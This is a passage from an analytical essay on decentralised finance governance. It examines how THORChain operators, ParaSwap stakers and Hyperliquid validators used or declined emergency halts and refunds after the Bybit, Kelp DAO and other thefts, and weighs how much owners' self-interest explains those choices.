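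Operators must post a bond in RUNE, THORChain's token, and can lose it for misconduct. The April edition of THORChain's *State of the Network* (2026) lists 93 active nodes with an average bond of about 963,000 RUNE, worth $564,000. Operators used to receive newly released RUNE as well as fees, but they voted to end this in February 2025. According to THORChain's *Q1 2025 Report* (2025), operators and liquidity providers now earn only from swaps.

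An operator therefore has both an income right and a control right. The average one resembles the 1% holder in the model, but is far more likely to be pivotal, because a handful of votes can stop the network. THORChain (2026) describes three ways to do it:

- Any single node can pause the whole network for 720 blocks, which is a little over an hour. Each further node that joins in adds another 720 blocks, and each node that votes to resume takes 720 away. A node can do this only once between "churns", the reshuffles of active operators that normally happen every three days.
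- Three nodes can vote for a halt with no time limit. Four can overturn it, five can restore it, and so on. In other words, the larger side wins as long as it has at least three votes.
- An automatic "solvency checker" compares the vaults' balances with the network's own records. If the vaults are more than 1% short on some blockchain, and more than 66% of nodes report the shortfall, trading on that blockchain stops without a vote.

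Operators can also choose how much to stop. THORChain's *Network Halts* lists separate settings for halting trading, outgoing payments and deposits, and operators can apply most of them to a single blockchain such as Ethereum.

The one-node pause dates from 2021, after thieves had robbed THORChain several times. Until then, a shutdown required a public call from the lead developers and the cooperation of a third of the nodes. THORChain said at the time that operators had spotted the earlier attacks very quickly but had no setting they could use on their own to respond. The developers decided to give each operator a "big red button".

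The design note for the button, THORChain's *[ADD] THORNode Network Timeouts*, also addressed the risk that operators would press it too often. The developers assumed operators wouldn't, because frequent halts would put customers off and "adversely affect the value of RUNE bonded by Nodes". They relied on operators' financial interests to prevent needless pauses, but didn't discuss whether the same interests might prevent necessary ones.

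### January 2025: freezing the customers' withdrawals

THORChain used to offer savings accounts and loans under the name THORFi. The network destroyed RUNE when a customer took out a loan and created RUNE when the customer repaid it. As a simplified example, suppose a loan backed by one bitcoin destroyed 10,000 RUNE. If RUNE then lost half its value against bitcoin, repaying the loan would create 20,000 RUNE. The new tokens would push the price down further, so the next repayment would create even more.

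RUNE lost value. By January 2025, THORChain owed savers about $96 million and borrowers about $106 million, according to its *THORFi Unwind* (2025). Protos' *THORChain pauses lending, savings but $200M restructure ‘no big deal’* reported a warning from TCB, a pseudonymous community member, that only $107 million of liquidity backed these debts.

On 9 January somebody used an administrator's key, which the developers still had, to pause both programs. Blockworks' *ThorChain struggles following executive decision* attributed the pause to the founder, John-Paul Thorbjornsen, and the development team, who wanted it to last a year. Operators reversed the pause after six hours and 40 minutes. Many people objected to the use of such a key in a supposedly decentralised network, and the developers soon removed it.

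Operators changed course on 24 January, when four of them voted at 01:51 to pause lending. Savings followed a minute later. THORChain's explanation was that a rush of repayments would create so much RUNE that liquidity providers could end up with nothing. The Block's *Rune drops 30% as THORChain suspends THORFi operations amid 'restructuring' efforts* (2025) quoted the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who compared the pause to a "bankruptcy freeze". Ordinary swaps continued, so operators gave up little or no fee income.

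The freeze hurt customers, who could no longer withdraw their money. In early February, 67% of the operators approved a settlement that replaced the debts with a new token, TCY. Whether or not they wanted a right to future income, savers and borrowers would get one TCY for each dollar they were owed, and TCY holders would together receive 10% of the network's revenue indefinitely.

### February 2025: the Bybit money

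On 21 February 2025 the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, stole about $1.4 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. Most of it was ether, which the thieves wanted to turn into bitcoin. According to Bybit's chief executive, quoted in The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*, 72% of the stolen money went through THORChain.

Three operators voted to pause ether trading on 26 February. Lim reported in *Bybit Hackers Launder Funds Through Thorchain, Shattering Daily Volume Record* that TCB was one of them. The three operators wanted time to install code that would deal with the stolen money, according to THORChain University's *TCU THORChain Updates Feb 2025* (2025). Other operators overturned the pause within half an hour.

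Two of the developers who wanted to block the thieves had little influence on the result. According to ForkLog, Oleg Petrov had already written code to block them, but he had no vote because he didn't operate a node. Pluto, the pseudonymous chief developer, resigned the next day.

Between 22 February and 3 March, THORChain handled $5.9 billion of swaps and earned $5.5 million. DL News' *Thorchain watched Lazarus launder $900m in stolen crypto* described the $5.5 million as what the operators made from the thieves' transactions. That is probably too high, because the figure covers every customer's swaps over those ten days and liquidity providers took part of the fees.

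Rekt's *THORChain* (2026), a highly critical account, gives a much higher estimate of at least $12 million, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis. That would be more than four-fifths of the $14.4 million in swap fees that THORChain reported for the entire quarter. The estimate is hard to believe unless it includes fees that went to other businesses, such as the websites that send customers to THORChain.

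Even if operators had received the whole $5.5 million, it would have come to about $55,000 each. The token's price may have mattered more to them. RUNE rose from $1.21 on the day of the theft to $1.63 six days later before falling back. Someone with a million RUNE was briefly $420,000 richer on paper. A THORChain user called Diplo, who isn't known to have been an operator, acknowledged on X that the volume was coming from Lazarus and added, "who really cares, it's a win for tc".

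Unlike in The DAO and Compound, the owners here both knew about the problem and were able to act. The theft had been in the news for five days, and anyone could follow the stolen ether on the blockchain. The three votes stopped the trading until other operators restarted it, so the delay came from what a majority of the voters wanted.

Their reasons are harder to establish. Thorbjornsen told DL News that operators would have had to halt the entire network to stop the thieves, and that customers would have gone to a competitor. The first claim doesn't fit THORChain's documentation, which lists a setting that halts trades on a single blockchain. On 2 February, less than three weeks before the theft, the automatic checker paused swaps on Ethereum alone, and they resumed within an hour.

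The second claim is more serious because it bears on q, the chance that a pause would prevent the harm. Suppose a ten-day stop would have cost an operator $55,000 and had a 1% chance of keeping $1 billion from the thieves. For an operator who bore none of the theft loss, stopping would break even if they valued each dollar of other people's money at about half a cent. But an operator who was certain the thieves would succeed anyway would put q at zero and keep trading, no matter how much they cared about the victims.

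The thieves had alternatives, and Lim cites a user who thought they had turned to THORChain because a rival had locked them out. But THORChain was handling nearly three-quarters of the money and may have been hard to replace. A pause might at least have slowed the thieves while investigators and other exchanges tried to catch up.

TCB's case for stopping also rested partly on self-interest. TCB argued that companies would refuse to send money through a network that tolerated such customers, which would hurt THORChain in the long run. In the model's terms, TCB thought the own-loss share was higher than the other operators did.

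### April 2026: the Kelp DAO money

Fourteen months later, operators faced much the same decision. Thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a blockchain finance project, and Lazarus was again the main suspect. After the Arbitrum network froze part of the money, the thieves hurried to move the rest. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported on 21 April that they had moved about $175 million into two new wallets and were sending it through platforms including THORChain.

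THORChain's daily volume was between $20 million and $60 million for most of the month, then reached about $310 million on 21 April and $459 million the next day. The Block's *Kelp DAO exploiter launders $80 million worth of ETH, mostly through THORChain* (2026) reported that the network made around $456,000 in 24 hours.

Nobody has published a precise figure for the fees from the stolen money, but THORChain's monthly accounts allow a reasonable estimate. Total income rose by about $900,000, from roughly $800,000 in March to $1.71 million in April, and THORChain linked the rise in volume to the theft (without naming Kelp DAO). Blockport's *Hackers Launder Hundreds of Millions Through THORChain*, a weaker source, gives a figure of $910,000.

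The effect on operators was noticeable. The annualized yield on RUNE over the previous seven days peaked at 107% on 25 April. This appears to be the return on bonded tokens. If so, the average bond earned about $11,600 that week, compared with the $1,100 to $1,900 it would have earned at the yields of early May.

No operator is reported to have called a vote to pause this time. In a statement that The Block quoted, THORChain said it had no administrator's key and no controlling person or entity, and called itself "neutral because the code is neutral, and the nodes enforce it". This was accurate but incomplete, because three operators could still have halted trading, at least until four others disagreed.

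### May 2026: a theft from THORChain

The next theft was from THORChain itself. A new operator joined on 13 May 2026 and was assigned to one of the vaults. THORChain (2026) later explained how this person stole the key.

Each operator creates encrypted key material so that the operators can sign payments together without revealing their fragments of the key to one another. The attacker's material contained a hidden flaw that passed the network's checks. The attacker then made joint signing fail 864 times in about two and a half days. Nobody noticed because failures are common, but each one leaked a little information about the other operators' fragments, until the attacker could reconstruct the whole key and sign payments alone.

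On 15 May the attacker took about $10.7 million. The attacker's bond was supposed to make theft unprofitable, but it was about 635,000 RUNE, worth around $370,000 at that month's prices. THORChain confiscated all of it, which still left the attacker more than $10 million ahead.

The solvency checker detected the gap within minutes and had halted signing and trading on six blockchains within about 52 minutes, too late to save the stolen money. When activity didn't resume, operators and other members of the community began to investigate, and one of them called for a global halt shortly after 09:00. Between 18 and 20 operators then added their one-node pauses, while others cast the three votes needed to halt trading, signing and the reshuffling of operators. The network had stopped completely within about two hours of the alarm.

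Trading did not resume until 22 June, according to THORChain (2026). In the meantime, operators installed a repair and voted on how to cover the loss. Developers asked for votes at each step. According to their announcements on THORChain's Telegram channel, operators would first isolate the robbed vault and check everyone's key fragments, then restore signing and move to new vaults, and finally resume trading.

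According to the May edition of THORChain's *State of the Network* (2026), the network earned about $411,000 in swap fees in the 15 days before the theft, or roughly $27,000 a day. At that rate, the 38-day trading closure cost about $1 million in fees.

Under THORChain's recovery plan, *ADR 028*, the loss from the theft fell first on the network's own reserve, then on savers who still had deposits, and then on the treasury. Ordinary liquidity providers lost nothing, and innocent operators who had shared the vault with the attacker kept their bonds. So even here operators avoided most of the direct loss, although RUNE fell by 15% on the news, according to Rekt. A fall of that size takes about $85,000 off the value of an average bond.

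### Who lost and what the operators did

| | Who stood to lose | Own-loss share | Operators' income | What operators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THORFi, January 2025 | RUNE owners and liquidity providers without a freeze; savers and borrowers with one | High | Swap fees continued; customers later got 10% of revenue | Froze withdrawals a minute after voting began, but two weeks after reversing an earlier freeze |
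| Bybit, February 2025 | Bybit | Near zero | Up to $5.5 million in fees over ten days, shared with liquidity providers | Paused ether trading five days after the theft; reversed this within 30 minutes |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | Kelp DAO and its users | Near zero | About $0.9 million in extra fees, also shared | Kept trading |
| Vault theft, May 2026 | The network's reserve and treasury, and some savers | High | About $1 million in fees lost during the closure, also shared | Stopped everything within about two hours of the alarm; stayed closed for 38 days |

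The operators stopped all or part of the network when most of the harm would fall on its owners, but let it run when the harm fell on outsiders. The model predicts this behavior from owners who care mainly about their own money.

April and May 2026 make the best comparison because the income at stake was similar. The stolen Kelp DAO money brought in about $0.9 million, and the closure in May cost about $1 million. Operators were apparently willing to give up that much income to protect the network's vaults, but not to obstruct people laundering a stranger's money. (They didn't know in May how long the closure would last, though once a thief had shown that a vault's key could leak, reopening without a repair would have endangered everything the network held.)

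If the operators had done nothing in January 2025, RUNE owners and liquidity providers would have borne much of the loss. The freeze moved the immediate burden to the savers and borrowers. The own-loss share is fixed in the model, but owners who control a pause button can also use it to shift the loss to others. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, made a similar complaint during the Bybit affair, when The Defiant reported her saying that THORChain had frozen legitimate customers' money but no stolen money.

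Four decisions are a small sample. Operators join and leave, so the group that voted in 2026 was not exactly the group that voted in 2025. There are also other explanations for the pattern.

### The operators' defence

THORChain's *Emergency Procedures* advises operators to hide their identities even during a crisis, so developers and supporters have made most of the public arguments for leaving the network open. Thorbjornsen told DL News that operators are "not there to form an opinion on who should use the chain".

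Chad Barraford, a THORChain developer, and several colleagues defended the decision at more length in an online discussion on 23 April 2026, summarised in *THORSday Community Space* (Raynalytics, 2026). They regarded THORChain as neutral infrastructure. A participant called Patriot compared it to a road that criminals also use, and said that "the highway is necessary for society to function". Barraford complained that nobody blamed Ethereum or Bitcoin for processing the same thieves' payments.

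That comparison overlooks that no three miners can halt Bitcoin, whereas THORChain's developers deliberately gave its operators a quick way to halt the network, and operators have used it.

Barraford and the others also argued that a pause wasn't realistic because the stolen money would still exist when it ended, so "you never restart". That follows only if the network has to stay closed until the money is gone. In February 2025 the operators who favoured a pause wanted one long enough to install some code, and a one-node pause ends by itself after little more than an hour.

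The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss if it is about future requests to block people than if it is about future restarts. An exchange that blocks one thief can expect requests from other victims, and from governments that want other people blocked. Its operators would have to judge each case and might face legal consequences for mistakes. The model leaves out these later requests because it counts only the cost of a single pause.

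Another objection was that filters don't work. SwapKit, a service that sends trades to THORChain, has some of the most sophisticated filters available, according to the participants, but it missed the largest swap of stolen money. They said a thief could avoid detection by passing the money through three wallets. If so, selective blocking would achieve little. A general pause in ether trading wouldn't have needed a filter, but it would also have stopped every honest customer from selling ether, and bitcoin–ether swaps were the network's largest source of fees.

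In both laundering cases, neutrality was also the profitable choice for the operators, so we can't tell from their decisions whether they believe in it or choose it because it pays. Two other episodes are a little more informative.

One is the reversal on 9 January 2025, when operators overturned a pause that would have protected the value of their own tokens, apparently in part because the developers had imposed it with a special key. This suggests at least some operators cared about how the network is governed, even at some risk to themselves. But two weeks later they imposed a similar freeze by their own votes, so they seem to have been more concerned with who may stop the network than with whether customers should always be free to use it.

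The other decision came after the theft in May 2026. THORChain announced that it would not censor the attacker's swaps once trading resumed, according to Coinlive. Its willingness to stay neutral toward someone who had just robbed it is fairly good evidence that its commitment to neutrality is sincere. But THORChain gave up little by doing so, because blocking the swaps would not by itself have recovered the money, and the network would earn fees on any swaps the thief made.

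### What the alarm measures

The difference in speed is partly technical. The solvency checker looks for money missing from THORChain's vaults. A thief who swaps stolen ether for bitcoin receives only the value they paid in, minus fees, so the balances stay correct and the checker isn't triggered. In May, software had halted trading on several blockchains before any person intervened, whereas in February 2025 three operators had to propose a stop that others opposed.

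A missing alarm can't explain why operators restarted trading after the three votes, since by then they knew about the stolen money. But it may have made trading harder to stop. An automatic halt keeps the network closed until people act to reopen it. When thieves are trading normally, people have to act to close the network, and a few objectors can reopen it.

The emergency rules have a similar gap. THORChain's guidance reserves its "critical" category for threats to funds in the network's pools and vaults and "anything that poses an existential risk to the protocol". The two lower categories cover disruptions and minor faults, and none of the three mentions harm to people outside the network. When the network's own funds are threatened, the guidance tells operators to pause if there is any doubt, says the community will support them, and includes the slogan "Halt Earn, Halt Often!"

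An operator who followed these rules closely would have had no official reason to treat the Bybit money as an emergency. The current version of the rules mentions the removal of the administrator's key, so it was probably written in February 2025 or later. Operators may not have had this exact text at the time. TCB could also have argued that laundering more than $1 billion for North Korea was an existential risk, given how governments might react.

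THORChain's developers designed the alarm and the rules, and its operators run them. Both groups had learned from thefts of the network's own money. In 2021 they delayed large outgoing payments by up to an hour so that an operator would have time to trap stolen funds, and they warned that trading volumes might drop as a result. They were willing to lose customers to protect the vaults, but they built no comparable safeguard for outsiders. The technical explanation therefore leaves the question of what the owners cared about partly unanswered.

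### A break-in and an unwanted customer

A break-in also differs from money laundering in ways unrelated to self-interest. When a vault is missing $10 million, operators can check the balance themselves, and nobody disputes that something is wrong or that the losses will grow if the thief can still open vaults. Deciding that a customer is a criminal takes evidence and judgement, and refusing service to everyone to stop one customer is drastic.

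This would be a good reason to hesitate in a doubtful case, but the Bybit theft was not doubtful. The exchange had announced its loss, investigators were publishing the thieves' addresses, and trading volume was obviously abnormal. DL News read the operators' Discord conversations and found that they disagreed about whether to act, with one side appalled and the other committed to keeping the network open to anyone.

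The benefit of stopping was less certain in February, though. A halt in May clearly protected the remaining vaults, but in February the money had already left Bybit, and a halt could only have made it harder to hide. An operator with a modest concern for outsiders might therefore have voted to stop in May but not in February, even if the owners' share of the harm had been the same both times. The own-loss share fits all four decisions, but the certainty of the harm and the usefulness of a stop changed along with it, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

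### Chainflip locked the thieves out

Chainflip, a competing network for swaps between blockchains, faced the same thieves and made the opposite decision. On 22 February 2025, the day after the Bybit theft, it put its main trading website into maintenance mode to stop the hackers from swapping their ether there. It then prepared a software upgrade, version 1.7.10, to block illicit money more reliably, as CoinJournal's *Chainflip plans upgrade to block Bybit hackers* (2025) reported. It also worked with partners to improve customer screening.

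Chainflip closed its website for a short time, changed its code and carried on trading, which makes it difficult to argue that a decentralised exchange can't turn anybody away. Its task may have been easier than THORChain's, because it could start by closing one website, while customers reach THORChain through many. But Petrov had written blocking code for THORChain too, and the operators who wanted a pause wanted it for that kind of work.

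Chainflip is weaker evidence that owners will sacrifice income for strangers. Its team said the community supported the upgrade because illicit money "endangers the protocol by exposing [liquidity providers] to too much risk." This argument concerns the network's own losses, much like TCB's warning that companies would avoid THORChain. If Chainflip's members believed it, they had a financial reason to shut the thieves out, and under the model even selfish owners would agree to do so.

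The operators of the two networks may therefore have differed less in their concern for Bybit than in how much they expected the stolen money to cost them. THORChain's operators saw record volumes and a rising token price, and in April 2026 they had evidence that customers hadn't abandoned them over Bybit. About 25,000 new wallets used THORChain that month, up from 21,000 in March.

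## ParaSwap: a vote on giving back income from stolen money

The Bybit thieves also used ParaSwap (since renamed Velora), a service that searches many exchanges for the best price and sends each trade there. Nobody asked ParaSwap's owners to stop the swaps at the time, but the owners still had the fees. In March 2025 they voted on whether to give that money to Bybit, and the result was almost a tie.

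### Whose fees were they?

The thieves swapped $195 million through ParaSwap and paid almost $100,000 in fees, according to DL News' *Bybit seeks return of fees from DeFi exchange*. Bybit's request to the DAO, *PIP-59*, lists eight transactions and puts the total fees at 44.67 wrapped ether, a token worth the same as ether. That was about three weeks of ParaSwap's income at its average rate since 2023, based on figures in *Driving Protocol Success through Optimized Governance* (2024), a review by the delegate SEEDGov.

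Members said on the DAO's forum that 80% of all fees belonged to people who had staked PSP, ParaSwap's token, and 20% to the DAO. Velora's *What is PSP 2.0?* confirms this. Fees built up over 28 days, and stakers could claim their share a week later, which left time to check the figures. ParaSwap's staff worked out the shares by hand, and a committee sent the money.

Bybit first asked for all 44.67 ether. It had publicly offered 10% to anyone who helped recover the stolen money, and several members thought ParaSwap should get the same share, so Bybit reduced its request to 40.203 ether. The proposal would freeze the whole sum, so stakers would apparently receive none of it.

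| Wrapped ether | Bybit | Stakers | DAO treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fees | 0 | 35.7 | 8.9 |
| Bybit's final proposal | 40.2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One member's compromise: pay the stakers and hold the DAO's share in reserve | Up to 8.9 | 35.7 | Whatever Bybit didn't get |

The vote is an unusually direct test of owners' willingness to intervene, because they were able to return the money and everyone knew where it had come from. They also voted with the same staked tokens that earned the fees, as the Velora Governance Task Force's *GTF second quarterly report* confirms.

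### A margin worth $1,700

Voting on Bybit's *PIP-59* ran from 15 to 20 March. The vote record shows 263.69 million votes for returning the money, 263.59 million against and 4.76 million abstentions. The proposal passed by about 100,000 votes out of 532 million.

*ParaSwap/Velora Delegate Incentives Program* (2025) gives a price of 1.72 cents per token for early April, so 100,000 tokens cost about $1,700. The winning side may have needed even fewer, because some tokens seem to have carried extra votes. *PSP 2.0 Renaissance*, the original plan for the staking system, gave more weight to tokens staked in a trading pool, and the votes cast on Bybit's request outnumbered the tokens staked.

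Turnout was far above the DAO's record of 366 million, as given in *PIP-58*, a proposal from a few weeks earlier. But few people were voting. The Velora Governance Task Force's *GTF first quarterly report* gives an average of 67 addresses per vote that winter, and in November 2024, 65 voters had 83% of the voting power.

The largest known voter was probably Avantgarde, a delegate with about 98 million votes. *PIP-58* also lists SEEDGov with 27.7 million, Ignas with 21.1 million, Citizen42 with 17 million and Curia with 15.9 million. The smallest delegate listed had 0.9 million votes, nine times the final margin, so any listed delegate who voted yes could have reversed the result by switching sides. The listed figures add up to 227 million votes, although the proposal gives the total as 277 million, so at least about half the votes on Bybit's request must have come from other people, including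 some large anonymous holders.

Delegates probably favoured the refund more than other voters did. None of the five delegates DL News interviewed planned to vote to keep the money, while many ordinary members on the forum objected to returning it. Curia reports in its voting record that it voted yes. SEEDGov had promised its support if Bybit accepted the 10% deduction and added a legal release, and Bybit did both.

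The size of the gap depends mostly on how Avantgarde voted, which is unclear. If all the listed delegates voted yes with the voting power on the list, voters not on the list opposed the refund by about seven to one. If Avantgarde was the only listed delegate to vote no, voters not on the list opposed it by only about 55% to 45%.

Delegates had different incentives from the stakers they represented. They were voting largely with other people's tokens, so those people would bear much of the loss if the income was returned. They were also publicly identifiable and had more to fear from a lawsuit or bad press than an anonymous holder did. ParaSwap had just begun paying nine of them up to $2,500 a month to vote and explain their decisions, whichever side they took.

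As at Balancer, the vote took place off the blockchain, so someone with access to the treasury still had to send the money. No one has publicly confirmed that it was sent, although a payment to the address in Bybit's proposal would be visible on the blockchain.

### The case for keeping the money

Opponents of the refund argued that ParaSwap had earned its fee. ParaSwap had never held the stolen ether and had received only a fee for swapping it. One opponent compared Bybit to a bank that asks a bakery for $50 because a robber spent some of the loot on a chocolate cake, and pointed out that PayPal and Stripe keep their processing fees when a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

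The bakery comparison is convincing for a baker who doesn't know about the robbery, but less convincing for one who has found out and still has the robber's cash, separate from the other money in the till. ParaSwap was in roughly the second position, since Bybit had identified the exact transactions.

Others used the same neutrality argument as THORChain's defenders to oppose refunds. SEEDGov's post on *PIP-59* accepted the principle but denied that it applied, because a refund would leave the exchange open to anyone and affect only money that the DAO already controlled. SEEDGov asked why people, who had to decide where that money went anyway, shouldn't give it to the victim. This is a good answer to the neutrality argument because ParaSwap, unlike THORChain, could help Bybit without refusing a customer or stopping trade.

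The argument about precedent is stronger. If Bybit could reclaim fees, so could every other victim whose money had passed through ParaSwap, perhaps after several earlier transfers. One delegate replied that the DAO could make an exception for a theft this large, since checking every small claim would be impractical. An opponent asked why the victims of a smaller thief deserved less. SEEDGov wanted the vote to set no precedent and the DAO to write general rules afterwards, but this meant members had to vote without knowing the rules.

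Some members didn't think Bybit needed the money. Its chief executive had assured customers that it could cover the loss, and ParaSwap's DAO was much poorer. One member wanted at least half of any refund converted into PSP and staked for a long time, so that ParaSwap would get something in return.

### The case for giving it back

Supporters of the refund argued briefly that it would be wrong for ParaSwap to profit from a crime. They spent more time on what might happen to ParaSwap if it kept the money.

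Gabriel Shapiro, a lawyer who specialises in blockchain finance, told DL News that the DAO could face money-laundering allegations. Shapiro thought it even more likely that Bybit could sue for conversion, or wrongly keeping someone else's property. In another post on *PIP-59*, a member said they didn't want to end up like the developer of Tornado Cash, whom prosecutors had pursued over software that thieves used to hide stolen money. Bybit's release was supposed to protect the DAO and its members from claims arising from the refund, but it couldn't stop a government from bringing a case.

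SEEDGov also argued that a refund would be good for stakers' investments. ParaSwap was about to replace its token and hoped that large exchanges would list the new one. A reputation for keeping North Korean hackers' money might put the exchanges off. Opponents thought a refund would damage ParaSwap's reputation, because its users valued a service that didn't take sides.

### How generous was a yes vote?

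About 400 million tokens were staked at the time, so the stakers' share of the fees (roughly $80,000) came to $200 per million tokens, which were worth about $17,200. If the refund raised the token's price by a little over 1%, or prevented a fall of that size, even a selfish staker would gain more than they lost. The yes votes therefore don't show that half the voters were willing to give up income for a stranger.

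The model in the second section suggests that many of them had other reasons. Someone with 1% of the staked tokens would give up about $800 so that Bybit could have $90,000. On moral grounds alone, they would vote yes if they valued a dollar for Bybit at least as much as about 0.9 cents of their own. That is about nine times the concern needed in the earlier pause example, because a refund only moves money from one owner to another, while the pause prevented far more harm than it cost.

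If stakers felt responsible only for their proportional share of the harm, as Hart and Zingales assumed in 2017, they would have to care about Bybit almost as much as about themselves to vote for returning the income. It is hard to believe that half of them cared that much.

The no votes don't prove greed either, because a staker who feared a flood of claims would vote the same way as one who wanted the $200. Few voters published their reasons, and those who did may have wanted to impress their readers.

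A vote to pause a profitable agent would also differ from the ParaSwap vote, where the harm was over and the cost was small and known in advance. Owners who will give back three weeks' income might refuse to switch off an agent for an unknown length of time, especially if the news would lower the token's price. Conversely, someone who thinks Bybit has no right to a refund might gladly stop a theft in progress.

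### Two earlier requests

In 2023 ParaSwap's DAO had debated a similar request, after a hacker used the service to launder tokens stolen from a crypto casino, but the proposal never went to a vote. During the Bybit debate, one member cited it as a case in which the DAO had "ruled" against a refund. DL News also reported at first that members had voted the proposal down, then corrected the article.

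The 2023 request is therefore poor evidence of what owners wanted, because a DAO keeps the money by default unless somebody organises a vote. But by 2025 some members remembered that default as a decision and cited it as a reason to refuse Bybit.

The other request came from ParaSwap's own customers. In March 2024 a flaw in its new software exposed their money to thieves, and ParaSwap couldn't recover about $364,000 of it. BeInCrypto reported that 96.81% of the vote supported a grant from the DAO to help refund the customers, even though their losses were several times larger than the fees Bybit wanted.

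ParaSwap's owners were evidently willing to pay for some harms. The difference between the two votes fits the pattern at THORChain, because a service that abandons its own customers can expect to lose business. But ParaSwap was responsible for the faulty software and not for the theft at Bybit, so a fair-minded owner with no interest in future profits could have voted differently in the two cases. The grant came from the DAO, so it may also have cost stakers less directly.

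### Paying stakers before anyone can ask

Near the start of the debate, one opponent suggested that ParaSwap pay stakers automatically every day. If it had already been doing this, 35.7 ether would have gone to more than 4,000 stakers within a day of the thieves' swaps. When Bybit made its request in early March, members could have voted only on returning the treasury's 8.9 ether, worth about $20,000. To recover the rest, Bybit would have had to persuade or sue thousands of mostly anonymous people, many of whom had received less than $200.

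If a program had paid the stolen money out to stakers automatically, nobody would have had to vote to keep it. Each staker could truthfully have said that they were paid before they knew anything about it and had no power over the other stakers' shares. Automatic payout similarly leaves an agent's owners unable to return its income, whether or not they want to.

Some members saw this as an advantage. The post that mentioned Tornado Cash recommended returning Bybit's money, then paying stakers automatically and more often, so that in future ParaSwap could keep its revenue, stay neutral and avoid legal trouble. A third post on *PIP-59* also supported the refund and favoured automation because it would reduce "the scope of governance". SEEDGov expected automation to prevent similar disputes. Some supporters of the refund were therefore recommending a system that would make future refunds of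 stolen money very hard.

There were better reasons for automation too. The DAO had approved it before the Bybit theft, to reduce the staff's workload and the risk of mistakes. Automation also makes it harder for insiders to delay payments or favour their friends. Curia, which voted for the refund, still worried that the DAO might take back income that stakers had earned in good faith.

A program can keep most of these benefits without paying everyone at once. ParaSwap could have automated the calculations but kept the one-week wait, or held back only fees from unusually large trades. If an agent earns money continuously, the length of the delay determines how much income its owners can still return when they learn of a harm. Bybit asked for the money back less than two weeks after the theft, and the vote ended 27 days after the theft. A one-week delay would have been too short unless somebody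 could extend it while the members voted.

Prompt payment also might not give stakers the legal protection they hoped for. Shapiro warned that the tokens could be subject to forfeiture, and a large staker whose identity is known might still be worth pursuing. THORChain already sends fees automatically to hundreds of liquidity providers. According to DL News, this would make the fees much harder for Bybit to recover. Bybit hadn't said whether it would try.

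ParaSwap made its first automated payouts in spring 2025, but each still needed an approved proposal, so members kept some chance to intervene. The last payout was in November 2025, according to Staking Rewards' *ParaSwap SRB*. The Defiant's *Velora DAO Votes to Wind Down, Hand Operations to Laita Labs* reports that in April 2026 holders voted to end staking and give all the revenue to Laita Labs, the company that had built the service, now called Velora. Holders can still vote on a few structural matters, but if another thief uses Velora, Laita Labs will collect the fees and decide whether to return them.

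## Hyperliquid, Arbitrum and Maker: emergency powers held by a few

ParaSwap's vote ended 27 days after the thieves had taken the money. Stopping something while it is still happening usually means giving a small group the power to halt it. A small group can act quickly, and each member's vote is nearly always decisive. How members use that power depends partly on how they are paid and what they lose by acting. At the exchange Hyperliquid, the people who held the power had their own money at stake. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, pays an elected committee a flat fee. Maker, which issues a digital dollar, let a minority of its token holders shut it down, but destroyed the tokens of everyone who took part.

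### Hyperliquid closes a market

Hyperliquid's customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date. A "long" trader gains when the price rises, and a "short" trader gains when it falls. Customers can also deposit money in a shared vault, HLP, which takes the other side of trades and takes over the positions of traders whose collateral runs out. Validators run the network's computers, lock up its token, HYPE, and supply the prices that determine who owes what.

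On 26 March 2025 a trader spread about $7.2 million over three accounts and took both long and short positions in a joke token called JELLY. The price shot up, and the vault ended up holding the short position. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short-squeeze, delists token* (2025) put the vault's potential loss at $12 million and the trader's paper profit at $8.2 million. The exchanges Binance and OKX then listed JELLY futures. cryptonewz's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025) reported that the price rose 560% after Binance's listing, and that the vault was down $13.5 million at one point.

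The validators removed JELLY from the exchange and closed everyone's positions. According to Hyperliquid's announcement, reproduced by ForkLog, they had "convened and voted" after suspicious trading. The announcement does not show how each validator voted.

They also chose the closing price. According to FXStreet, they set it at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its short position. The vault closed its position in 392 million tokens with a profit of $703,000. At the market price of $0.037555, about four times higher, it would have lost about $10.3 million.

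The vault's depositors therefore gained about $11 million from the choice of price, at the expense of traders who had bet on JELLY rising. Some of these traders were probably innocent. Hyperliquid promised in its announcement that the foundation behind the exchange would compensate everyone except those whose accounts were flagged as suspicious. The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* reports the later terms, under which the foundation would refund eligible traders as if their positions had closed at $0.037555.

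Blockworks objected that the validators had overridden the market to help the exchange's own balance sheet. It described the arrangement as a "validator put", a term it borrowed from the investment firm Galois Capital. A put is an option that protects its owner against a fall in price. Depositors would keep the vault's profits in normal times and could expect validators to rescue them from a large loss, so anyone trading against the vault faced the risk that validators would change the rules in its favor. Gracy Chen, who runs the competing exchange Bitget, called the decision "immature, unethical, and unprofessional", according to AMBCrypto.

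There was a reasonable case for closing the market, since settling at the market price would have rewarded somebody who had apparently manipulated it. But the validators could have closed it without choosing a price that gave the vault a profit. For example, they could have paid honest traders at the market price and withheld money only from suspicious accounts. The foundation's refund had much the same effect for honest traders, but the vault kept its profit.

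The decision resembles THORChain's freeze of its savings accounts, in which the owners also used a halt to shift their loss onto customers, though Hyperliquid immediately promised to repay all but the suspicious ones. Hyperliquid's decision shows that a small group with a financial interest can act very quickly when its own side is losing, but it is little evidence of whether validators would act for outsiders.

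Hyperliquid has since moved delisting votes onto the blockchain, where each validator's vote counts in proportion to the HYPE staked with it. According to AMBCrypto, the software delists an asset automatically once enough stake supports the delisting. This makes the votes public but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The foundation also runs at least five validators, and CryptoRank reported that it planned to use four of them in a test vote three days after the JELLY decision.

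### Arbitrum freezes a stranger's stolen money

Holders of ARB, Arbitrum's token, elect a Security Council of twelve people, and nine must sign an emergency action. Each member receives $5,000 a month in ARB, according to *Security Council Members*. *Discussion*, a forum post on improving the council, explains that organisers don't emphasise the pay because they want to avoid attracting candidates interested only in the money.

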